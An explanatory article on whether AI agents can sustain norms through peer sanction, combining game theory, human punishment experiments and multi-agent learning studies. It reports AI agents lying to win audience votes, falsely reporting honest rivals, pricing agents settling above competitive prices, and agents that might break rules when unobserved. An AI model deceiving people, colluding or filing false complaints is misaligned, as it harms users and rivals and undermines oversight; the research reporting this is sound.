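# Peer Sanction and Norm Formation Among AI Agents

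## What does it mean for AI agents to keep one another in line?

A language-model agent is an AI system that uses a language model, a program trained to produce text, to act over many steps. To do so, it may use memory, tools or messages to others. Companies now put these agents into marketplaces, discussion boards and social networks, where they meet agents owned by others and no owner controls more than a few of the participants. Such a group might still maintain rules through peer sanction, in which members penalize one another for breaking the rules, without a central authority. Neighbours, traders and colleagues have long done this by arguing, gossiping and refusing to deal with offenders. Researchers are now studying whether AI agents can do it too.

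In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), Ye and Steinhardt simulated a social network of marketing agents. Each agent gets a product and writes posts about it. Sixty-four simulated users vote for the posts they prefer, and these votes are the agents' only reward. The agents' instructions contain advertising standards, adapted from Meta's, that forbid deceptive claims. But the agents compete for the same votes, and a false claim can be an easy way to win them.

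Suppose an agent selling earphones posts that they run for twelve hours on a charge, when they run for six. A rival could dispute the claim by replying under the post and asking for a source, leaving the seller to produce one or correct itself in front of the users. Agents that noticed the falsehood could damage the seller's reputation by telling others, who would then discount its next post even if they never saw this one. They could punish the seller by reporting it to the platform, which in the simulation can remove an agent so that it earns nothing more. They could also refuse to deal with the seller by no longer sharing its posts or trading information with it, and if the whole group did this, the seller would be excluded. Ye and Steinhardt built in reports and private messages, and some of their agents promptly reported honest rivals.

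Competing for approval can give AI agents a reason to lie. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models on whichever of their messages a simulated audience preferred. After training, one version of the Llama model won about 56 per cent of its sales contests against the untrained model, while the share of its pitches that misdescribed the product rose slightly, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. On social media, the Qwen model's rate of disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, though the Llama model's fell. Such misconduct appeared even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful, so a written rule was not enough to prevent it.

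### Norms and two games

A norm is a shared rule of behaviour that the members of a group maintain by how they react to those who follow or break it. The ban on deceptive claims in the agents' instructions becomes a norm only when the agents treat liars differently from honest sellers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. In the entry's example, a single thief who enters an honest community meets hostility, but when a large band of thieves arrives, the residents stop expecting honesty and lose their own reason to be honest.

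A convention is easier to keep because it is a shared choice that each member wants to match when the others make it, such as driving on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) repeats David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat with a common stroke. Nobody has to punish a rower for losing the stroke, since he only slows himself down. Honest advertising is different because a liar gains more when users trust what they read. A sanction, meaning a penalty that others impose on the rule-breaker, has to offset that gain.

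The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the sanction must be. Two marketing agents each choose to be honest or to lie. The table lists their votes, with the first agent's first.

| | Second is honest | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| First is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First lies | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* requires only that T > R > P > S, where T is what a lone liar gets (here 5), R is what each agent gets when both are honest (3), P is what each gets when both lie (1), and S is what a lone honest agent gets (0). The first agent gets more by lying whatever the second does, receiving 5 instead of 3 if the second is honest and 1 instead of 0 if the second lies. The same is true for the second agent, so both lie, although both would do better if both were honest. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody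 could gain by changing only their own choice.

Now suppose honest agents report liars, and a reported liar loses 3. Lying to an honest rival then yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from joint honesty, so joint honesty becomes an equilibrium. Any penalty above 2 has this effect. But if two liars never report each other, joint lying remains an equilibrium too, because an agent that turned honest alone would drop from 1 to 0. Which equilibrium the group settles into depends on what its members expect of one another. Bicchieri describes the same change in the game, though in her account the right expectations can produce it even without a penalty.

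The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Four agents hold 10 tokens each and may pay any number into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among all four, regardless of who paid. If all four pay in everything, each ends with 16. If nobody pays, each keeps 10. If one agent, called a free rider, keeps its tokens while the other three pay in everything, it ends with 22 and the others end with 12. Each token paid in returns only 0.4 to the agent that paid it, so an agent always earns the most by keeping everything, whatever the others do. On the advertising network, the pot is the users' trust, which honest posts build up and every seller draws on. Reporting liars is also a public good, because everyone gains when a liar is gone but only the reporter does the work. An honest agent that leaves the reporting to others is a second-order free rider.

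### Values in the model or judgements in the group

Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave acceptably, tries to put values into a single model rather than starting from groups. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, takes the standards from a written document instead. With either method, the finished model keeps its values wherever it is used.

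The economist and law professor Gillian Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that this misunderstands human beings, and that a method built on the mistake will be neither robust nor safe. She starts with the division of labour. If one person fetches water and another picks berries, each can specialise only if confident of a share in what the other brings back. Groups create that confidence with rules, such as that everybody helps and everybody in camp eats. The rules hold even though members have different preferences, because they share a judgement of which acts are acceptable, and because people unaffected by an offence will still punish the offender, which is called third-party punishment.

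The theory behind this is a model that Hadfield and Barry Weingast published in 2012. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies it to AI agents. The model is about why self-interested people would bother to punish and how they come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms are about why people comply. If both problems are solved, compliance follows, because people avoid what others punish. The essay leaves the first problem open but gives several possible answers. People may have an inborn taste for punishing wrongdoers, there may be a metanorm that those who fail to punish should themselves be punished, or people may punish to show that they still support the order, so that it does not collapse. The last two require only agents that pursue their interests, not human psychology,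 so the theory can also apply to machines, but only to the extent that they have something to gain or lose.

To punish the same things, the members of a group need a common source that sorts acts into punishable and not punishable. Hadfield calls this source a classification institution. In a small band, it may be just talk around the fire. Larger and more varied groups face new cases and disagreements, so they turn to elders, then to courts and legislatures.

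If this is right, norms are the equilibrium of what a community's members keep doing, and they change, so nobody could copy them out of people's heads as a fixed set of facts. Instructions also can't cover every case in advance. In Hadfield's example, a robot trained to carry boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path because its reward doesn't account for vases. A worker paid a dollar a box walks around the vase, expecting that breaking it could lead to docked wages, dismissal or a reputation for stupidity. The contract doesn't cover vases either, so the worker is guided by how the community would probably react.

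Hadfield concludes that AI agents need normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what it accepts and what it punishes. The Knight Institute essay adds two requirements. Agents will need institutions they can consult at their own speed, such as registries, reputation networks and juries whose rulings a program can query. They must also help punish violations, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts court orders. If AI buyers replaced human ones and did not care about the violations, the firm would have less reason to obey. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also discusses normative competence, based on a similar concern that agents in formerly human jobs will strain human norms until they break down.

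Hadfield's audience raised good objections. One questioner suggested that each person already carries a model of the group's norms, which training could extract. Hadfield agreed but replied that people keep updating that model, as they did over masks during the Covid pandemic. This is a strong argument against a system that never looks at its surroundings, but it does not show that developers could do without training, since something has to make an agent attend to sanctions. Another objection was that an agent good at reading norms will read bad ones just as well, and many human norms are discriminatory or wasteful. Hadfield granted that terrible communities exist, called them a human problem, and thought it undemocratic for researchers to decide for everyone which values are good. A third questioner feared that institutions full of AI would drift away from people. Hadfield answered that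 aligning AI with institutions is different from letting it take part in them. The later essay makes that distinction hard to maintain, because an agent that helps decide which firms get business is already taking part in enforcement.

Current agents do not yet appear to have the ability that Hadfield argues they would need. In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, put a newcomer agent among agents that followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because". If the newcomer followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning on hard exam questions; otherwise they answered only "No response." Newcomers with only a memory of past rounds mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a frontier model. Extra components for inferring norms helped a good deal, but the agents then copied other members' personal quirks along with the rule.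 They did this even when a quirk put them at a disadvantage, such as opening each answer with a sonnet under a 200-word limit. Children in comparable experiments copy more selectively.

Competence alone would not be enough. Hadfield and colleagues distinguish it from normative compliance, which means following a rule even when a breach would go unpunished. A merely competent agent could break rules when unobserved. *Norms at a Price* (2026) raises the same doubt about training, arguing that scoring a model's behaviour selects for good conduct under evaluation. Where a prohibition is clear, the paper instead recommends designing the system so that the forbidden options are unavailable. Peer sanctions also penalise only observed behaviour, so the same doubt applies to them.

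### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists studying multi-agent systems, in which many software agents interact, took up norms in the 1990s, and more widely in the 2000s, to keep order among agents that come and go. Hollander and Wu (2011) surveyed this research in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*. Designers wrote norms into agents as logical obligations, if-then rules or strings of ones and zeros. Some norms came from an authority, and others emerged from the agents' interactions. Researchers usually said that a norm had emerged once a preset share of the population adopted the behaviour. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), that share ranged from 35 to 100 per cent. The paper also argues that this definition does not suit language models, because it presupposes a mechanism designed into the agents.

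Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield brought the theory of third-party punishment into alignment research with *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). They modelled a group that announces rules and relies wholly on volunteers to enforce them. Some of its rules are "silly", meaning that, like many dress codes, they have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Members can still tell whether the group's order is holding by watching whether others enforce these rules. Gillian Hadfield's laboratory has since tested whether agents that learn by trial and error fit in better when they all look to one authority, which the researchers call an altar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes 2024 work by Horiguchi and colleagues, who looked for norms arising among language-model agents, drawing on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's metanorm games.

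### Three goals that come apart

Research on this subject has three goals that are easy to confuse: getting agents to cooperate with each other, to obey a stated rule, and to act well towards people. An experiment can succeed at one without providing evidence about the others.

"Cooperation" is the most misleading word. The table above could also describe the pricing agents of two shops, with charging a high price in place of honesty and undercutting in place of lying. If both agents charge a high price, each gets 3. If only one undercuts, it gets 5, and if both do, each gets 1. Sanctioning undercutting would help the agents cooperate, but customers would pay more, and an agent that treated customers well would be breaking the group's norm. Ye and Steinhardt cite research in which pricing agents competing for profit did settle above the competitive price.

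Obeying a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent does any good. The earphone seller could delete the false figure and mislead just as well with true ones. A newcomer that learned to write "brimble" would have followed its group's rule perfectly without helping anyone outside the group.

Sometimes the goals coincide. In another of Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents fish a shared lake under rules adapted from a United Nations code for responsible fisheries. An agent that limits its catch cooperates with the other agents, follows the rules, and leaves fish for the people who will want them later.

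## How does punishment by peers hold a norm in place?

A penalty deters only if somebody is willing to impose it, and whoever does usually gives up time, loses a trading partner or risks a fight. Experimental economists model this by adding a second stage to the public goods game, in which players can pay to punish each other. Suppose the four players in the earlier game each start with 20 tokens instead of 10, and every token given still returns 0.4 to each player. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 32. If one player gives nothing, that player ends with 44 and the other three with 24 each, so the free rider gains 12 and each of the others loses 8.

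In the second stage, the players see what each has given, and any of them may pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. Since the free rider gained 12, the contributors must spend more than 4 tokens in total to make free riding a loss. If each contributor pays 2, their 6 tokens remove 18. The free rider is left with 26, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing, and each contributor ends with 22.

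Each contributor would still rather let the other two pay for the punishment. A contributor who pays nothing toward it ends the round with 24 instead of 22, whatever the others spend. If the free rider then starts contributing, that contributor also collects the extra 8 in every later round, just as the punishers do. In a group that stays together, even a lone punisher could come out ahead by spending 5 once to gain 8 in each later round. But each contributor gains more if somebody else spends the 5, so all three may wait. If the players will never meet again, a punisher gets nothing back.

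The group also has to recover its losses. The round of punishment destroyed 24 tokens: the 6 that the contributors spent and the 18 that they removed. A reformed free rider raises the group's total from 116 to 128 a round, so the group needs two rounds of full contribution to break even. A threat that everyone believes avoids this loss, since nobody has to carry it out.

Contributors who never punish do at least as well as those who punish. If people copy whoever earns the most, punishers become rare, and free riding becomes advantageous again. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review, calls this the second-order free-rider problem. A large group can't rely on tit for tat instead, because a member who stops contributing in protest hurts the other contributors as well as the free rider. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) cites models in which natural selection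 is unlikely to favour this kind of reciprocal cooperation in groups of more than about ten, unless the members are close relatives.

### Punishing those who look away

Robert Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) proposes that a norm can be held in place by a metanorm, a second norm of punishing those who fail to punish defectors. He simulated 20 agents with repeated chances to defect. Defecting earns an agent 3 points and takes 1 point from every other agent. Before each choice, the agent knows the probability, between 0 and 1, that any given onlooker will see it defect. It defects if that probability is below its "boldness". Its "vengefulness" is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. Punishing takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the defector. After every four rounds, high scorers leave two copies of themselves and low scorers leave none, with occasional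 random changes.

When agents could punish only defectors, vengeful agents lost points by punishing while everybody benefited, so vengefulness tended to fall and boldness to rise. Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents could also punish those that overlooked a defection. Each such punishment took 9 points from the punished agent and, as before, 2 from the punisher. The same vengefulness governed both kinds of punishment. In all five of his runs, each 100 generations long, the agents came to punish reliably and defect rarely.

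Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Their results matched his after 100 generations, but the norm usually collapsed over the longer span.

A defector gains 3 points and each rival loses 1, which gives the defector a relative lead of 4. If every agent is vengeful and each of the 19 onlookers sees the act with probability S, the defector loses 171S on average to punishment, and each onlooker loses 2S by punishing. The lead disappears when S reaches 4/169, about 2.4 per cent, so agents defect only when S is below that level. But an onlooker who notices a defection and lets it pass is just as unlikely to be caught. At that level of boldness, an onlooker loses about 2.6 on average by overlooking a defection, barely more than the 2 lost by punishing it. If boldness drifts below about 1.9 per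 cent, an onlooker loses less by forgiving. Forgiving agents then spread, which weakens the metanorm further, and boldness returns.

When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because agents now broke it often enough to keep metapunishment in regular use. When they instead cut the metanorm's costs and penalties to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They considered the lower values more realistic, since people may complain to a colleague who comes late to a meeting but rarely to colleagues who didn't complain about it. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 a round by defecting and lose up to 3,078 for being too lenient.

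Replications also disagree about whether the norm needs a single trait to govern both kinds of punishment. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that the norm could last without one, because agents that obeyed the rule and left enforcement to others would win. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, broadly supported Axelrod but found no need for the single trait. Metanorms can clearly sustain a rule for a while, but how long depends on modelling choices that Axelrod made more or less arbitrarily. That matters for building the mechanism into machines, which computer scientists have tried in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* and, more recently, with language models.

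### Punishment can hold up almost any rule

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) describes two ways punishment can survive. In the first, a punisher gains more from the cooperation it compels than it loses by compelling everyone else. Punishers then persist alongside members who cooperate but don't punish and members who cooperate only after being punished. In the second, members follow a "moralistic" strategy of cooperating, punishing those who don't, and punishing those who fail to punish. If the penalties are large enough, nobody gains by departing from that strategy once it is common.

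The moralistic strategy can also stabilise other behaviour, which is what the words in brackets in the title refer to. The same four players could, for example, have a rule that each burns 5 tokens every round. A player who refuses saves 5 tokens but loses 9 if the other three each spend 1 on punishing the refusal. A player who thinks the rule absurd and declines to punish a refuser saves 1 token but loses 6 if two others each spend 1 on punishing that player. So everybody burns 5 tokens, and the group is 20 poorer every round.

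Henrich and Boyd's model contains the same result in a formula. Let C be the cost of cooperating, N the size of the group, p the share of members who punish, ρ what each punishment takes from its target, and e the chance that someone who means to cooperate or punish fails to. The advantage of cooperating over defecting is then

(1 − e) × [N × p × (1 − e) × ρ − C].

The benefit that cooperation brings to the group does not affect whether punishment can keep a norm stable, because cooperators and defectors share that benefit equally. A useless rule can therefore be as stable as a vital one if the punishers are equally numerous and severe.

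If second-order punishers keep first-order punishers honest, somebody must keep the second-order punishers honest, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd stop this regress with conformity. In their model, people mostly copy the successful, but they also have some tendency to copy the majority. To sustain cooperation without punishment, the second tendency would have to outweigh the first, and a culture that conformist could never adopt anything new. Sustaining punishment takes much less conformity, because where nearly everybody cooperates there is little to punish except honest slips, and those who shirk punishing save very little. The weight on conformity has to exceed only about e × φ/ρ, where e is the rate of slips, φ is what a punisher pays and ρ is what the punished person loses. With slips 5 per cent of the time and the usual price of 1 token to remove 3, that is about 1.7 per cent.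 Each further level of punishment is used more rarely still, so at some level even a slight tendency to copy the majority is enough. Once punishment is secure at that level, self-interest secures the level below it, and so on down to cooperation.

The argument explains how punishing persists where it is already common, but not how it starts. It also depends on a habit of copying that AI agents may or may not have. The newcomer agents in *Reading the Room* behaved as if they had it, since they picked up their group's useless quirks along with its rule. This kind of conformity stabilises bad rules as readily as good ones.

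People sometimes enforce rules that make them all poorer. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* altered the public goods game so that every contribution reduced the group's earnings as well as the contributor's. Players still contributed more when they could punish one another. In a second experiment, most participants judged it inappropriate to keep their tokens, even though doing so was better for everybody. They had apparently applied the usual norm of contributing to a game where contributing did harm.

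If punishment can hold useless norms in place as easily as useful ones, something else must explain why so many human norms are useful. Henrich and Boyd suggest that groups with cooperative norms do better than others, and that their norms then spread to other groups. This process needs many groups with different norms and enough time for the worse norms to die out. A single network of AI agents that all run on a few models might have neither.

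### Experiments with people

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had students play a game in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Some groups stayed together, while others changed members every round. Without punishment, contributions fell to very low levels. With punishment, they averaged between 50 and 95 per cent of the tokens, depending on the version of the game. The further a player's contribution fell below the others', the more heavily the others punished that player.

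The two economists later ran a stricter test with 240 students, who never met the same partner twice and could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another student. Punishers could not recover the cost, so a selfish player had no reason to punish. Over six rounds, 84 per cent of the students punished at least once, and in about three-quarters of all punishments an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger at free riders. Anger solves the second-order problem because an angry person finds it unpleasant to leave the offender alone. A software agent has no such motive unless its developers or its training data supply one.

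Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) then ran the game in 16 cities and found that the effect of punishment varied widely between them. Without punishment, the cities were fairly similar. Discover magazine reported that players at first gave between 8 and 14 of their 20 tokens, and that the average fell to about 5. With punishment, contributions averaged 18 tokens in Boston but fewer than 6 in Athens. The main difference was antisocial punishment, in which players punish people who gave as much as they did or more. This was rare in Boston but common in Muscat and Athens, where generous players had little reason to stay generous.

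Some of the antisocial punishment was probably revenge, because players who had lost tokens to punishers in one round punished others more in the next. It was also more common where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging and where the rule of law was weak. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* notes that it is rarer in richer countries. The chapter hypothesizes that punishment regulates how much people invest in the nation, the village, the family or themselves, and that people are less inclined to punish generosity in those they regard as part of their own group. But wealth, trust and the rule of law tend to occur together, and 16 cities are too few to separate their effects.

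Antisocial punishment, in which defectors punish cooperators, has a free-rider problem too. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) models players who interact only with their neighbours. Some defectors give up part of their payoff to punish cooperators, while others defect but leave the punishing to others. The defectors who don't punish outcompete those who do, and under some conditions they form a buffer that shields the cooperators who punish. But this depends on punishment substantially reducing the punisher's own payoff. If an agent loses almost nothing by a hostile act, as might be true of a false complaint to a platform, it saves almost nothing by refraining.

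In most of these experiments, players could not tell who had punished them. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which they could punish their punishers in return. About a quarter of all punishments drew retaliation. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and these groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

A metanorm would need the same extra stage, since players must be able to see and punish how others punish. Laurent Denant-Boemont, David Masclet and Charles Noussair (2007) varied whether players could use this stage to punish those who had let a free rider off or to take revenge. Players did punish those who had let a free rider off, and this raised contributions, as Axelrod would have predicted. But players who had been punished also took revenge, which lowered contributions by more. With five rounds of unrestricted punishment, contributions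 and earnings were lower than with one.

### Do punishers gain?

In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Anna Dreber, David Rand and colleagues had 104 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Players could cooperate, defect, or punish by paying 1 to make their partner lose 4. The option to punish raised cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who used it most earned the least. Successful players responded to defection by defecting in turn.

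Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes an experiment by Gächter and colleagues in which 207 people played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. Each token invested paid half a token to every member, and punishers paid 1 token to remove 3 from another player. Over the long run, both groups and individuals were better off when punishment was possible. Punishment was costly in the early rounds, but afterwards the threat of it was mostly enough to keep players cooperating.

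The two findings are compatible. Dreber's team compared players within the same game, where those who pay to punish tend to earn less than those who don't, whereas Gächter's team compared people who could punish with people who couldn't. A group can gain from having punishers even if each punisher earns less than a bystander, which is the second-order problem again. Pairs also need punishment less, because withholding cooperation from a defector harms only the defector when there are two players, but harms everyone in a larger group.

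### Outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) accepted that people in experiments will pay to punish but doubted that this sustains cooperation elsewhere. He found little evidence in ethnographies of small stateless societies that individuals made real sacrifices or took real risks to punish free riders. People mocked offenders, gossiped about them or moved away. When they punished more harshly, they usually acted together after the group had agreed on it, so no one person gave up much or faced the offender's revenge alone. Experiments that let anonymous players remove each other's tokens may therefore reveal a real willingness to punish but make it seem more important than it is.

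Defenders of the experiments replied that effective punishment should be rare, because a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. The long game with fixed groups gives this some support. But the argument is hard to refute, because a lack of punishment would count in its favour, and even a well-kept norm should occasionally be broken and the violation punished.

Field evidence is a better reply. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011) studied cattle raids among the Turkana, herders in East Africa who assemble several hundred warriors without any central command. Communities there beat or fine men who desert or show cowardice. This large-scale third-party punishment sustains very dangerous cooperation. But the men of an offender's age group decide on the punishment and carry it out together, which fits Guala's description better than it fits the lone punisher of the laboratory. Loukas Balafoutas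 and Nikiforakis (2012) looked for lone punishers by having actors drop litter or block the escalator in an Athens metro station. Some passengers rebuked them, but most did not. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports considerable disagreement over whether people outside laboratory games, and outside Western, industrialised societies, punish altruistically.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real communities that had managed shared resources for generations, such as Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals, and compared them with cases where management had failed. In the communities that succeeded, members usually monitored one another or appointed monitors who answered to them, and they used graduated sanctions. A first offence brought a small fine or just a visit, and penalties rose for repeated or more serious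 offences, sometimes as far as expulsion. These communities also had quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. The farmers' water court in Valencia, for instance, has met weekly for centuries and decides cases on the spot.

A small fine can help hold a norm in place even when it is too small to deter free riding by itself, as when a free rider in the four-player game gains 12 tokens and loses 3. Ostrom's explanation was that most members are willing to follow the rule as long as others do. The fine shows the offender that people are watching and reassures everyone else that they are not being exploited. It also does little harm to a farmer who took water out of turn to save a dying crop, or who was wrongly accused of taking it. Heavily punishing a cooperative member by mistake would make an enemy of them, and retaliation ruined the groups in Nikiforakis's experiment.

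These communities also made enforcement easy or profitable. On canals where farmers take water in turn, the next in line is already waiting at the gate and notices if the current user runs over time. Where guards keep part of the fines, catching offenders earns them money. Such arrangements reduce the second-order problem without a metanorm or anger. It is less certain that mild sanctions make a commons last, since a community may be able to keep sanctions mild because it already trusts its members.

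### When peer punishment helps a group

Whether punishment sustains cooperation depends heavily on its cost. *The economics of altruistic punishment and the demise of cooperation* reports an experiment that varied what a punisher paid and what the target lost. Only cheap punishment with a large effect kept cooperation going, and even then the players lost more through punishment than they gained from cooperating. The game was short and partners changed, so the threat of punishment had little time to repay its cost. For it to do so, members have to expect a long future together and recognise one another from one round to the next. Neither is automatic for AI agents, because an owner can delete an agent and restart it under a new name.

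Peers who punish also need accurate information. Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner (2012) sometimes falsely showed players that a contributor had given nothing. Groups then earned less with moderate punishment than with none, because some of the punishment fell on contributors. When punishment was very severe, groups earned about as much as they did without it.

Punishers lose even less when they coordinate. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that in most models each punisher acts alone and regardless of what others do, so the first few punishers in a population lose heavily and die out. In their model, members first signal that they are willing to punish, and punish only if enough others have signalled too. The punishers' combined loss from punishing a free rider also shrinks as more members join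 in. A rare punisher then loses little by signalling, because it never punishes alone, and punishment can spread even when few members start out as punishers, raising the group's average earnings.

Talking can also do much to hold a norm in place. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) had groups of eight draw on a shared resource in the laboratory. Players who could neither talk nor fine one another overused it and got only about a fifth of the possible gain. When they could fine one another but not talk, they overused it somewhat less, but the fines cost more than they gained from this, leaving them with about a tenth. Groups that could talk once and then chose their own system of fines got about nine-tenths, and hardly anyone broke the agreement.

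## Can agents that learn by trial and error build norms through sanctions?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn it more reward. Several such learners can share one simulated world, where each one's actions change what the others see and earn. They tend to free ride because each is trained only on its own reward, and work that benefits everyone takes time away from collecting food.

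Learners that can attack each other may still not punish shirkers, because they may earn more by attacking rivals near the food. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers looked for what else such a group needs before its members use attacks as sanctions.

### A public record of punishments

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces an agent called the Classifier Norm Model. The first part of the model is a public record of approval and disapproval. Each agent has a beam that can hit others nearby. Whenever one agent has another in range, the simulation records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval, and every agent receives the whole record. The researchers compare the record to a database of honking that human drivers and self-driving cars could share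 without revealing anything else about themselves.

Next, each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that takes a scene as input and estimates how likely the group is to punish the agent in it. Nobody tells the network what is right or wrong. The training gives punishments and non-punishments equal total weight, so the estimate exceeds one half wherever punishment is more common than average, even if it is still rare.

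Finally, each agent gets a bonus for firing when its classifier's estimate is at least one half. If the estimate is lower, it gets a penalty for firing, which was twice the bonus in the main experiments. Obeying the norm earns no bonus, so agents learn to obey only because being hit lowers their reward.

If early, random firing happens to hit idle agents slightly more often than busy ones, the classifiers learn the pattern and firing at idlers becomes rewarding. Idlers then get hit more, which strengthens the pattern, until working becomes the better choice.

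Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games. In the first, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the patches, so everyone gets the most berries if nearly all the patches match. But half the agents get double reward from red and half from green, and planting earns nothing. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey after eating, so the others can see who isn't planting. In the second game, apples grow faster the more one of two kinds of pollution outweighs the other, so agents must both clean and choose the same kind to clean.

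Groups using the model earned more in both games than the same learners without the bonus, even after the researchers subtracted the harm done by punishment and left out the bonus itself. In the berry game, the leading colour came to cover more than half the patches on average. The number of hits was about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents hit. Some groups, however, settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. A norm that grows out of early accidents can easily be a poor one, and punishment will still maintain it.

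The researchers then changed parts of the model in the cleaning game. When each agent could learn only from sanctions it had witnessed, groups did better than without the model but worse than with the full record. Making the bonus and the penalty equal lowered earnings slightly.

The most serious failure occurred when the classifiers kept learning. In the main experiments, the researchers froze them after 50 million steps. Without the freeze, earnings rose sharply early on and then fell. The researchers weren't sure why but suggested two explanations. Once free riding becomes rare, many of the remaining hits may be stray ones on agents that are working, and the classifiers may learn to recommend more of these. Or the classifiers may forget how to judge behaviour they no longer see, which would let free riding return.

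In both explanations, a successful norm removes the evidence that agents learned it from. Freezing the classifiers avoids this problem, but agents then cannot update their idea of what the group disapproves of, and Hadfield's case for normative competence is based on the fact that norms change. The classifier also judges from a single image, so it can recognise offences that leave a visible mark, such as a grey body, but not a false claim about battery life.

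### Rules with no purpose

If agents see little punishment because a norm is well kept, a group might benefit from having additional rules that members sometimes break. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* makes a related argument for "silly" rules, which are otherwise pointless but let members see that enforcement works. Its example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, and they smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, which must be dark. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used only nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. The villagers mock the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with them.

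In the paper's model, a member must decide whether to stay in a group or leave for a safe payoff of zero. Staying is worthwhile only if enough of the others punish offenders, and the member doesn't know how many do. In each encounter, a bystander who is willing to punish signals this, which slightly lowers the bystander's own payoff. Under an important rule, the member gains if the bystander is willing and loses the same amount if not. Under a silly rule, the member has nothing at stake but still sees whether the bystander signals. After counting α punishers and β non-punishers, including its starting guesses, the member estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as α/(α + β).

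Silly rules create extra encounters without reducing the number that concern important rules. If nine encounters in ten concern silly rules, a member gets ten observations for each encounter in which it could lose something. When signalling doesn't reduce members' payoffs, more silly rules are always better. In simulations where it reduced payoffs only slightly, groups with many silly rules were more likely to survive when members wrongly believed that too few of them punished. These groups also broke up sooner when there really were too few punishers, which spared their members further losses. When signalling reduced payoffs more, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with few survived.

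*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports a different benefit. Eight learners at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries and could not easily tell which had poisoned it.

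In some populations, the poisonous berry was taboo, and eating it marked an agent by changing the colour that the others saw. An agent that hit an unmarked agent with the beam lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. An attacker that hit a marked agent also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Other populations had this taboo and a second one, on a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when their group had a taboo, and groups with a taboo earned more even after the losses from punishment. Groups that also had the silly taboo did better still, but only for part of training. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, these groups had a clear advantage over groups with a single taboo only in the fourth and fifth.

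Köster and colleagues attribute this advantage to practice. Agents have to learn to avoid each berry separately, but they can use the same skill of chasing and hitting to punish any offence. The second taboo gave them more offenders to practise on early in training. Once they punished reliably, an agent that broke either taboo was quickly and predictably punished, which made both taboos easier to learn. The researchers also tested trained agents in an empty room with a single object. Those trained under two taboos attacked a marked agent sooner and avoided the poisonous berry more.

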